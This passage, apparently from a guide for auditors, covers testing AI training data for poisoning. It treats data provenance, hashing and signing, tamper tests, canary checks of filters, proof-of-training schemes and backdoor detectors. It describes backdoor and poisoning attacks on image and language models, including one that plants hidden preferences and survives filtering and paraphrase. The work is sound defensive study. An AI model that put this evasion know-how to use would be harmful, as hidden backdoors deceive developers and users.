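*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the project's second audit, covered 3,916 datasets. For more than 55% of the content, the dataset's licence was inconsistent with the original source's restrictions. The audit also listed which models had produced the synthetic text datasets, and the most common entry, at 15.0%, was ChatGPT with no version given. Without the version, a tester can't tell which base model was used. This matters for subliminal learning, in which traits pass mostly between models with the same base.

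Finished models come with even less documentation. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, only 7.1% have metadata that lists any training dataset, and 29.6% have metadata that lists the model they started from. Written claims can also contradict each other. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found two cases where a paper's abstract described the origin of its data differently from its methods section.

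One remedy is a bill of materials, a machine-readable parts list. Companies already use these to list the libraries inside a program, and the two main standards now cover data as well. SPDX 3.0, which the Linux Foundation released in 2024, has a dataset profile with fields for how the data was collected and processed, and it can record which model trained on which dataset. CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation, has covered machine-learning models and their datasets since version 1.5 in 2023. The most useful part for a tester is the hashes, which both standards can include. The other fields contain whatever the supplier entered, so the tester has to compare them with the results of the tracing.

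Some researchers use language models to fill gaps in the record of a dataset's origins. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that search papers, repositories and blogs for the sources of a dataset, then for the sources of those sources. This could save weeks of reading, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) warns that a model can produce a plausible but false origin. A tester should therefore check each reported source before relying on it.

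NSA and its partners also want buyers to consider requiring formal certification that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. A supplier who has never looked for poisoned data can honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only known compromises. A tester should ask what the supplier searched for and how.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A manifest lists everything in a dataset with a hash, or fingerprint, for each item. Hashing the manifest itself gives one short digest for the whole dataset. The example below uses a toy method that can be worked out by hand, on a dataset of three mails with invented three-digit fingerprints. To get the digest, the method starts with 1. For each mail in turn, it multiplies the current number by 31, adds the mail's fingerprint and keeps the last three digits.

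Now suppose someone changes the label on the second mail from "spam" to "legitimate", which changes its fingerprint from 087 to 238.

| Mail | Original fingerprint | Running result | Fingerprint after the change | Running result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 443 | 412 | 443 |
| 2 | 087 | 820 | 238 | 971 |
| 3 | 655 | 075 | 655 | 756 |

The digest changes from 075 to 756, although the third mail is the same as before. The tester compares the individual fingerprints to find out which mail changed.

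A three-digit digest is useless for security, because an attacker who tried a thousand or so small changes would probably find one that also gives 075. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible digests, and nobody has published two different inputs with the same one. Even a tiny change to the input changes the digest completely. For example, the SHA-256 digest of the single character "0" begins with 5feceb66, and that of "1" begins with 6b86b273.

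A script that recomputes the hash of every file on the manifest will miss a file that isn't listed there, so the tester must also compare the list of files in storage with the manifest. The tester should compute the hashes on the storage that the training program reads from, because the model may train on a different copy from the one the supplier prepared for the audit.

An attacker who can change the data may also be able to replace the digest in the manifest. A digital signature makes this harder. The owner signs the digest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NSA and its partners recommend signing the original dataset and having each person who revises it sign the revision. A signature shows which key was used to sign the data, but not whether a thief used the key or whether the signer looked at the data first.

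An append-only log records every change in order, and each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Editing an old entry changes its hash, so it no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Someone who controls the entire log could still rebuild every entry from that point on, so an outsider needs to keep a recent hash to check the log against. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests committing the hashes of the training data to an append-only log before training starts, so that nobody can rewrite the history afterwards.

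A matching hash proves that the data have not changed since somebody took the hash, but not that they were harmless then. If the ten "invoice" mails reached the spam archive on Monday and the owner hashed and signed the archive on Tuesday, the hash and signature will still match. Every hash therefore needs a date, and the tester has to use other methods to check for earlier changes. For a web crawl, the earliest possible date is the day of the download, since no trusted original exists to compare with.

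Harmless changes also alter a hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove an attack. But every mismatch should be traceable to a recorded processing step, and an unexplained mismatch deserves the same attention as the 250 extra documents.

### Trying to change the data

Hashes and logs protect a dataset only if they reveal tampering, so the tester should try tampering with the data to see whether they do. The test needs written permission, agreed dates and a staff member who can stop it. The tester works on a copy of the storage, or adds harmless marked records and removes them afterwards.

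Ordinary user accounts are the most informative ones to test. In the scenario that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the intruders have an engineer's stolen password, so a test that starts with a top administrator's account would not show what that engineer's account can do. Before each attempt, the tester writes down what should happen.

| Account | Attempt | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling worker | Change a label after the job has closed | The system blocks and logs it |
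| Data supplier | Add a record to the supplier's own folder | The system accepts it, logs the supplier's name and holds the record for checking |
| Data supplier | Add a record to another supplier's folder | The system blocks and logs it |
| Engineer on another project | Delete a record that has passed the filters | The system blocks and logs it, and alerts the data team |
| Storage administrator | Edit an old log entry | The system blocks it, or the next check of the log exposes it |

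A test should report separately whether the log recorded a change and whether anyone noticed it. If the tester changes a label on Monday and the log records it, but nobody has asked about it by Friday, the logging works but nobody is reading the log. The time until somebody reacts is also worth reporting.

The last safeguard to test is the check made when a training run reads the data. NSA and its partners recommend checking the database's certificate each time a training run accesses the database, and aborting the run if the check fails. The tester can alter one record in the copy and start a small training job. If the job runs to the end, the organisation may have hashes and signatures that no program ever checks, a problem the old face datasets described in the previous section also had.

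A failed attempt shows that one account couldn't make one change by one path during the test. It provides little evidence of what an account with more rights could do or whether the storage software has flaws, which an ordinary penetration test should examine. For the most advanced models, Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise larger exercises, in which teams from the intelligence agencies attack AI companies' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison the models.

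### Sending canaries through the filters

The checks so far concern unauthorised changes, but much poisoned data arrives by authorised routes, such as a crawler, where only a filter can stop it. NSA and its partners describe filtering as "a best-effort endeavor" and say that, ideally, developers should provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results. Canary testing is one way to get such results. The tester writes harmless records that the filters are meant to catch, sends them through a test copy of the pipeline, and counts how many get through. Unlike tests that plant known poison and retrain the model, canary testing involves no training.

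Antivirus testers have used a simple canary for decades. The EICAR test file is a harmless string of characters that antivirus makers have agreed their programs should flag. Flagging it shows that a scanner is switched on, but not how well the scanner recognises anything else. A useful canary for a data filter has to resemble real poison without being on the filter's list of known examples.

Each canary needs a mark that lets the tester find it again but that the filter can't use. An identifier in a separate field works if the filter reads only the text. The tester also has to record which step removed each canary. If the canaries are too similar, the step that deletes duplicates may remove most of them, and without this record the tester could attribute those removals to the poison filter. Ordinary documents should go through at the same time, because a filter that removes everything would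 also catch every canary.

Suppose the filter catches 188 of 200 canaries, or 94%. Another 200 canaries of the same kind might have given 92% or 96%, so the result needs a confidence interval. With $\hat p$ for the share caught, $n$ for the number of canaries and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for shares, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

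For 188 out of 200, this gives a range of 89.8% to 96.5%. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to place about 2,500 at the lower figure and about 7,000 at the upper one.

If the filter catches every canary, the calculation is quicker. A filter with a miss rate of $m$ catches all $n$ canaries with probability $(1-m)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives a miss rate of roughly $3/n$, the highest that is reasonably compatible with catching every canary. Catching 300 out of 300 therefore supports a claim that the filter catches at least 99% of canaries. To support the 99.9% that Banerjee and Aarne assume, it would have to catch about 3,000 without a miss.

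These formulas assume that the canaries are independent. If the tester made 300 canaries by filling in ten templates, and the filter treats all canaries from one template alike, the test has only ten independent trials. Ten catches out of ten support a detection rate of only about 74%.

The interval also covers only the kinds of poison that the canaries represent. It accounts for chance in which canaries the tester wrote, but not for an attacker who writes something different. A filter that catches 300 passages of random symbols might miss all the routine-looking technical notes that Hu and colleagues used, or a list of three-digit numbers from a teacher model. Results for different kinds should be kept separate. If the filter catches all of 100 gibberish canaries and 40 of 100 technical notes, the combined rate of 70% is too low for gibberish and too high for technical notes.

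In May 2025 the NSA and its partners also recommended adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples that the filters miss. Souly and colleagues' 250-document result, published later that year, suggests this is poor protection against backdoors.

### Was the model trained on the declared data?

A dataset can pass all these tests and still not be the one that produced the model. For example, a developer might hand over a clean dataset but leave out 5,000 other examples used in training. Repeating the whole training run would check this directly, but it takes as much computation as the original, and small differences in hardware lead to slightly different parameters even when the data and procedure are the same.

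*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as a procedure that a developer uses to convince an auditor that a model came from a particular dataset. The developer hands over the data, the training code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. The auditor can then run three main checks.

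The cheapest relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For a training example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the auditor computes

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d$$

This number jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$, then slowly declines. If the developer claims to have trained on a batch of documents between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, the number for those documents should jump at the sixth. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern. In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the method could also detect when the developer had secretly skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

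The second check covers the order of the data. Without it, a dishonest developer could search for an innocent-looking dataset, or an order of the examples, that leads to the same final parameters. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues compute the random seed from the hashes of all the training examples. The seed fixes both the starting parameters and the order, so changing a single character in one example gives a completely different training run. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the data in advance.

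The third check is to repeat the training between two checkpoints and compare the results. It is the most reliable of the three but takes the most computation, so the auditor can do it for only a few stretches of the training. The first two checks together take 1.3% of the computation used in the original training when the auditor looks at 1% of the examples, not counting any retraining.

Undeclared additions are the main weakness when testing for data poisoning. The memory check can't find them because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. When Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code or 50% ordinary text to one stretch of training, the parameters moved unusually far in that stretch, so the auditor knew where to retrain. But they say the method misses small additions and can't detect inserted backdoors. This is because a poisoning attack can be tiny compared with the training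 run. Their GPT-2 run had 18,000 batches of 491,520 tokens each. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor had about 420,000 tokens in total, which would fit into one batch.

### Replaying a random selection of steps

Two methods published in 2026 go further by recording training as it happens and replaying parts that the trainer can't predict. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a customer who sends data and a model to an outside company for fine-tuning, much as in *BadNets*. The company commits to its checkpoints before it learns which stretches of training the auditors will repeat. The auditors compare gradients rather than parameters, and reject differences larger than those seen in honest runs on different hardware. None of the attacks tested got past this check, including one designed to stay within the permitted differences. That attack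 did get past the method of Choi and colleagues in at least one setting.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) keep a signed record of every training update, with a hash of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the parameters before and after. A small program replays a random selection of updates. When it replayed 1% of updates in their tests, it detected undeclared additions of the size used in poisoning research almost every time, including additions that the older method missed.

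| Method | Reported extra cost | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1.3% of the training computation, without retraining | The developer's settings, which could mask an attack |
| Su and colleagues | 14.3% more computation in total | Honest setting of the permitted differences, and an honest majority of auditors |
| Liu and Sharma | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory, for a model with 2 billion parameters | A protected program on the trainer's own machine |

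The overheads aren't directly comparable, and the 2026 results come from the people who built the systems. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or copy the protected program. They mention a stronger cryptographic alternative, but chose the program because it is faster.

Their attacks were also spread evenly over the training run, which makes them easier to catch by random replay. If $k$ updates used undeclared data and the program replays each update with probability $p$, the chance of replaying at least one of them is $1 - (1-p)^k$. If $p$ is 1% and 250 poisoned documents fall in 250 different updates, the chance is 92%. But Souly and colleagues also taught Pythia a backdoor with just four batches, all entirely poisoned. For four updates, the chance at the same $p$ is about 4%, and the program would have to replay more than half of the training run to raise it to 95%.

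### Proofs that reveal nothing else

The methods of Choi and colleagues and Su and colleagues require auditors to see the training data, which many companies will refuse to allow. Liu and Sharma designed their record to keep the details of the training private, but in practice it relies on the protected program. A zero-knowledge proof cryptographically proves a statement about secret data without revealing the data. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that every update followed from a dataset with a published hash. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to the data and the model, and an auditor can later ask for the result of any calculation on them. A tester could use this to search a secret dataset for a suspicious phrase.

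The obstacle is computing time. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs up to a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. Their own largest model is 200 times that size. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning with small add-ons as the natural place to start, because most of the model stays fixed.

Some proofs with a similar name require less computation but prove much less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) calls its method a proof of training, but the method proves only that a model with hidden parameters reaches a claimed score on a given set of test texts. The proof doesn't cover the training data, so a backdoored model that does well on ordinary text could pass, just as it passes a held-out test.

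*ZKPROV* (2025) proves that a model was trained on a dataset that an authority has approved. It does this without revealing the dataset's contents or checking how the training went. If a hospital's data office approves patient records that somebody has already poisoned, the proof will still be valid.

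## Searching a dataset for poisoned examples

Besides checking a dataset's records and signatures, a tester can search the examples themselves. A random sample will usually miss a few hundred poisoned examples among millions, so testers use detectors, which are programs that score how suspicious each example is. The tester sets a threshold, then reads or deletes everything that scores above it.

### False alarms when poison is rare

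Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 examples, of which 100 are poisoned. A detector flags 95% of the poisoned examples and 1% of the clean ones (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 95 poisoned examples and about 10,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged examples are poisoned.

With $d$ for the detection rate, $f$ for the false positive rate and $p$ for the poisoned share of the data, the share of flags that are right, called the precision, is

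$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Laboratory tests usually involve a much higher proportion of poison than this. If 1,500 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, about 75% of the same detector's flags are correct. High precision in a paper is therefore weak evidence of high precision on a dataset in which poison is rarer. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the flags in the dataset of a million to be correct.

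A second detector with the same error rates, run only on the flagged examples, would leave about 90 poisoned and 100 clean ones. But this assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, and both may well flag a harmless document in a rare dialect. A reviewer can also look for what the flagged examples have in common. If 95 of them contain the same odd phrase, counting phrases will put it at the top of the list.

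Deleting every flagged example takes much less work than reading each one. Losing 10,000 clean examples out of a million may do no measurable harm, but false alarms aren't spread evenly. If most of them are in one language with few examples in the dataset, deleting them could remove most of what the model would have learned about that language.

### Checking labels against similar examples

To compare examples, detectors usually run each one through a neural network and record the numbers in one of its last layers. This list of numbers is the example's feature vector, and examples that the network treats alike have similar vectors. Detectors rarely compare the raw data because two photographs of the same dog may have few matching pixels.

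A nearest-neighbour check uses feature vectors to find the $k$ examples most similar to each example, then scores it by the share of them that have a different label. If 17 of the 20 nearest neighbours of a picture labelled "cat" are labelled "dog", its score is 0.85. A threshold of 0.5 flags every example whose label differs from most of its neighbours' labels. Deep k-NN, a version from 2020, flags an example when the most common label among its neighbours differs from its own.

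Confident Learning, a standard method for finding labelling errors, uses predicted probabilities instead of neighbours. The tester splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so no example affects its own prediction. For each class, the method then averages the probability the model gave that class across the examples labelled with it. Suppose the average for "dog" is 70%. If a picture labelled "cat" gets 75% for "dog" and 20% for "cat", the method flags it as a probable dog.

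Neither method can distinguish a planted label from an honest mistake, and both can miss planted labels on examples that are close together. For example, if an attacker relabels 30 pictures of the same dog as "cat", each picture's nearest neighbours are also labelled "cat", so its label may not look wrong.

A check for wrong labels can catch some clean-label attacks, even though the poisoned examples are labelled correctly. These attacks alter a picture so that its features resemble those of another class, which means its neighbours in feature space have a different label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes Deep k-NN as a defence against such attacks.

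### Activation clustering

Two detectors from 2018 look for backdoors by searching for a hidden group among the examples with the same label. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a backdoored network reaches the same answer for different reasons. It recognises a real speed-limit sign by the sign's features, but it labels a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign because it has learned to respond to the sticker. The numbers in its last hidden layer, called activations, should therefore differ between the two cases.

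The method trains a network on the suspect data and records these activations for every training example. It groups the examples by label and, within each group, reduces each example's activations to about ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then divides each group into two clusters.

Since k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, the tester needs a way to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three:

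- Retrain the network without one cluster and use it to classify the examples in that cluster. Clean examples mostly get their own label, while poisoned ones mostly get the class they really came from. The ratio of the first result to the second was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.
- Compare the sizes of the clusters. In poisoned classes, the smaller cluster usually contained about as many examples as the attacker had added. Clean classes often divided close to evenly, but in the worst cases they divided 70 to 30.
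- Calculate a silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. Poisoned classes scored 0.09 to 0.33 and clean ones 0.07 to 0.11, so the ranges overlap.

Retraining was the most reliable of these and took the most computation. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the detection method sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs, or on film reviews in which positive reviews with a particular signature were labelled "negative". In the reviews, the main words in the smaller cluster included the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are strange words for negative reviews.

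All these backdoors paired a fixed, visible pattern with a false label, and the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the affected class. Later tests were harder. The 2021 overview reports that the features of clean and poisoned images overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested patterns that act like triggers in networks nobody had poisoned. The silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets containing these patterns, and many clean sets scored higher.

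### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also trained a network on the suspect data and treated each label separately, but they ranked the examples instead of clustering them. If poisoned examples lie far from the clean ones in feature space, they stretch the data in their own direction. The method looks for that direction in four steps:

1. Calculate the average feature vector of the class and subtract it from every vector.
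2. Find the direction $v$ in which the centred vectors vary most.
3. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction. With $r_i$ for the feature vector of example $i$ and $\bar r$ for the average, the score is $\big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain the network.

A small illustrative dataset has five examples, all labelled "bird", with two features each. Example E is a poisoned picture of an aeroplane. The average of the five is (3, 3), and the centred points vary most along the diagonal, where both features rise together. The score for a centred point $(a, b)$ is $(a+b)^2/2$.

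| Example | Features | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| B | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
| C | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| D | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| E (poisoned) | (7, 7) | (4, 4) | 32 |

The method fails when the clean examples differ more from each other than the poisoned ones differ from them. Suppose a class contains two kinds of bird, with clean features at (1, 1), (2, 3), (12, 3) and (13, 1), and a poisoned example at (7, 7). The points now vary most from left to right, and the poisoned example is in the middle of that range. The clean examples score 36, 25, 25 and 36, and the poisoned one scores 0, so the method removes clean birds and keeps the poisoned aeroplane.

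Tran and colleagues tested for this problem by merging cats and dogs into one class called "pets", and the method still worked. In their main tests on CIFAR-10, they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. One round of removal left ten or fewer poisoned images in most cases. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining the attack succeeded only 2.0% of the time, close to the 1.2% that ordinary errors would produce.

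The method removes 1.5 times as many examples as the tester thinks an attacker could have poisoned. A tester who allows for up to 500 poisoned images, but doesn't know which of the ten classes they are in, removes 750 images from each class. At least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed images are clean.

Rare poison is also harder to find with this method. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate poisoned from clean examples if the distance between the two groups' averages is at least

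$$\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, and $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. For a share of 10%, this distance is about 7.7 standard deviations. For 0.1% it is about 77. The method can work at shorter distances, but then it comes with no guarantee.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on an attack with correct labels and no visible trigger in the training images. The researchers told the detector which class was poisoned and let it pick 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. It found almost half of the poisoned images for one pair of classes and none for most of the others. A random choice of 135 images would have included about 17 poisoned ones, so the detector was giving its highest scores to unusual clean images.

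### SPECTRE

Poisoned examples distort the averages that a detector uses to find them. In the five-point table, the average of the clean examples is (2, 2), but adding example E moves it to (3, 3). SPECTRE (Hayase et al., 2021) estimates the average and spread of the clean examples using robust statistics, which limit how much a small group of examples can change an estimate. It then rescales the features so that ordinary variation is about equal in every direction, and scores each example by how far it stands out.

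In the example with two kinds of bird, the clean points have a standard deviation of about 5.5 horizontally and 1 vertically. The poisoned example is at the clean average horizontally but 5 units above it vertically. After rescaling, it is 5 standard deviations from the clean average, while no clean example is more than about 1.1 away in either direction. We know which points are clean here, but SPECTRE has to estimate their spread from the clean and poisoned examples together, which gets harder when the poison is subtle or the class is varied.

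SPECTRE's results differ a lot between datasets. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on a backdoor in small synthetic datasets made by condensing larger ones. It separated clean from poisoned examples in a set of house-number images but not in CIFAR-10. On STL10, another set of photographs, its accuracy was never above 50%, even though the researchers specified which class to search.

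### Features from a network that never saw the labels

These methods usually take their features from a network trained on the suspect data. If that data contains false labels, the network has learned to fit them, so its features may place a picture of a dog labelled "cat" among the cats. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) measured how much this matters, using an attack that changes 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 and none of the images. After training on one such set, a network classified 99.7% of truck images containing the attack's trigger as deer.

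In one experiment, the attack and the detector stayed fixed and only the source of the features changed. The results were measured by AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned example gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the dog-to-cat version of the attack, a nearest-neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.546 with features from the poisoned network and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels.

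The type of network could also have explained the difference, so Dey and Islam trained the original type on clean labels, and the same check then reached 0.995. A tester who has clean labels doesn't need this check, but the result shows that fitting the false labels had spoiled the features.

Detection alone doesn't make a model safe, so they also deleted the flagged images and trained a new network on the rest. Their best detector compares an image's DINOv2 features with the average features of each class, and gives the image a high score if another class fits much better than its labelled class.

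| Attack | Detector | Images deleted | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks classified as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks classified as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks classified as deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs classified as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs classified as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
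| Dogs classified as cats | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

A network trained on clean labels mistakes only 6.1% of the triggered dogs for cats, so the backdoor still works in the last row. Results were almost the same for two other pairs of similar classes, where 24–25% of attacks succeeded after the deletion.

The older methods deleted much more clean data. To catch 90% of the false labels in the truck attack, SPECTRE deleted 8,555 clean images, activation clustering 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145, compared with 69 for the class-average check. Part of this gap comes from having to search all ten classes. When Dey and Islam ran SPECTRE on the dog attack with the poisoned class specified, it did about as well as their own method.

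DINOv2 features can make a detector worse. Activation clustering doesn't use the labels. It searches for a group of examples with unusual features, which forms because the poisoned network has learned the trigger. When Dey and Islam applied it to DINOv2 features in the dog attack, its AUROC within the poisoned class fell from 0.903 to 0.122.

A good detection score could also mislead. In the dog attack, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average check, 0.959 against 0.951. But after each method deleted the same number of images, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with class averages. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but only the images near the top get deleted. A tester choosing a detector should therefore ask for the attack success rate after retraining.

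Dey and Islam then gave the attacker access to the detector's scores. The class-average check caught only 1.4% of the labels the attacker chose to evade it, while the nearest-neighbour check caught 58.5% of the same labels. In further tests, switching to a detector that the attacker hadn't prepared for didn't produce a clearly safer network.

The study used one dataset, one type of network, one working trigger and a poisoned share of 3%. DINOv2 already handles pictures like those in CIFAR-10 very well, but on medical scans or photographs of factory parts, its features might not group the classes well enough for the check to work. For a dataset of this size, extracting the features, checking the labels and training the final network took 1.08 times as long as training alone. SPECTRE took 2.00 times as long because it needs a network trained on the poisoned data first.

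### Starting from a few confirmed examples

Most detectors work without a known example of the poison. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) assume that a specialist has already examined a few images and found some poisoned ones. By default, SAGE starts from 20 images confirmed as clean (two from each CIFAR-10 class) and two confirmed as poisoned.

Twenty-two images are far too few to train a classifier, so SAGE only measures similarity to them. A network trained on a separate collection of photographs supplies the features. Let $s_j$ be the similarity between a new image and confirmed image $j$, and let $g_j$ be 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The new image's score is

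$$\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

The number $\tau$ sets how strongly the most similar images dominate the result. SAGE removes any image that scores 0.5 or more. With $\tau$ at 13, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all the clean ones scores 0.83. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.7, it would score 0.27 and stay in the dataset.

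Han and colleagues first tried three clean-label attacks, each designed to make a network misclassify one particular image. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and SAGE found at least 480 of them on average in every setting. It removed between 769 and 995 images, of which 35–51% were clean, and the attacks then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. Deep k-NN found only 19 to 219 of the poisoned images on average, yet no attack succeeded in more than four of 20 trials afterwards, so some attacks evidently fail once they lose part of their poison.

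On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, and the number of successful trials fell from six out of 20 to two.

The results were weaker for four clean-label backdoors, each poisoning 1% of the training set. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence.

| Backdoor | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
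| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% |

SAGE did better than the older methods on three of the four, but a backdoor that works 46% of the time is still dangerous. Another method, FLARE, cut the backdoor's success rate on those three to about 10% or less, but it deleted so much data that the networks' accuracy on clean images fell to 46–55%.

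The two confirmed poisoned images that SAGE needs are its hardest input to obtain. With 1% of the data poisoned, a specialist with perfect judgement would have to examine about 200 random images to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images of this kind. At that rate, an inspector would have to examine more than 1,400 images. This search would be impractical in a large pretraining set, where poison can be far rarer. SAGE therefore suits an organisation that already knows of an incident and wants to find the rest of the poison.

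It also assumes that the remaining poison resembles the confirmed examples. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would probably weaken the attack. Han and colleagues haven't tested this, or what happens when a specialist wrongly confirms a poisoned image as clean.

### Text datasets and language models as filters

Researchers have adapted some of these methods to text and code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to training data for code models. In its experiments, every attack reached a 100% success rate with as little as 1% of the data poisoned. But pretraining text has no classes, so a tester can't sort it by label first.

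Counting words is a simple alternative. A program compares how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and in a similar trusted one, then flags examples containing words that are unusually common in the suspect dataset. This can find a trigger that the investigator doesn't already know, as long as the trigger is a fixed word or phrase and the poisoned examples repeat it often enough to stand out.

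A language model can also search for examples with suspicious meanings, even when those examples have no words in common. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples and list suspicious themes, then remove every example that matched one. In a second version, they told the model exactly which attack to look for. No real tester would know this much, but this version shows how well such a filter could do under ideal conditions.

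| Dataset | Poison caught by word counts | Poison caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless personal details that match Hitler's | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor taught through questions about food | 0% | 100% |

The last two datasets come from Betley and colleagues' work on weird generalisation. For those, the language model had information about the attack, and the word counter had a clean version of the data for comparison. A tester without that information would probably do worse. Neither filter had such help with the fixed trigger word.

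Without a description of the attack, the language model also flagged 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 78,000 examples in the dataset of a million. Its false positive rate on the trigger-word dataset was 6.0%, but some of the examples it flagged there had no trigger and contained other harmful content, which a developer might want to remove anyway.

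### Poison that survives filtering

Draganov and colleagues built these filters to test them against their own attack. The attack uses ordinary-looking fine-tuning examples to plant a hidden preference, such as one for a religion or a politician. It builds on subliminal learning, but works much more reliably between unrelated models than earlier versions did.

The filters caught almost none of the poisoned examples. Even when given the target and the method, the language model flagged at most 5.8% of them, about the same share as the filters flagged in clean data. After fine-tuning on the filtered data, GPT-4.1 still named the planted favourite in 22–66% of its answers, compared with close to zero after training on clean data.

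The attack also survived, though not at full strength, when another model paraphrased every answer in the dataset. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of paraphrasing marginal, but it is larger than that in several of their own results. The table gives the share of answers in which each model named the target.

| Target | GPT-4.1, random 10% removed | GPT-4.1, all answers paraphrased | GPT-4.1 Mini, random 10% removed | GPT-4.1 Mini, all answers paraphrased |
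|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues report that the attack survived 11 defences. That count appears to include randomly removing 10% of examples, which is a control rather than a defence. The rest include activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE, which left GPT-4.1 Mini naming the target in 30–82% of its answers. Only a classifier that the researchers had trained on examples of the same poison clearly succeeded, and it stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

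Unless stated otherwise, every example in these datasets was poisoned. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for a small group that differs from a clean majority, which these datasets lacked. But filters that don't need a clean majority also failed, and a backdoor version survived in a dataset that was half clean.

The attack's strength depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. Adding clean examples should therefore weaken it, and an attacker who can insert only a few hundred examples would probably achieve little. The main risk is a supplier who provides most or all of the fine-tuning set. The examples looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, but they haven't tested whether human reviewers would notice anything.

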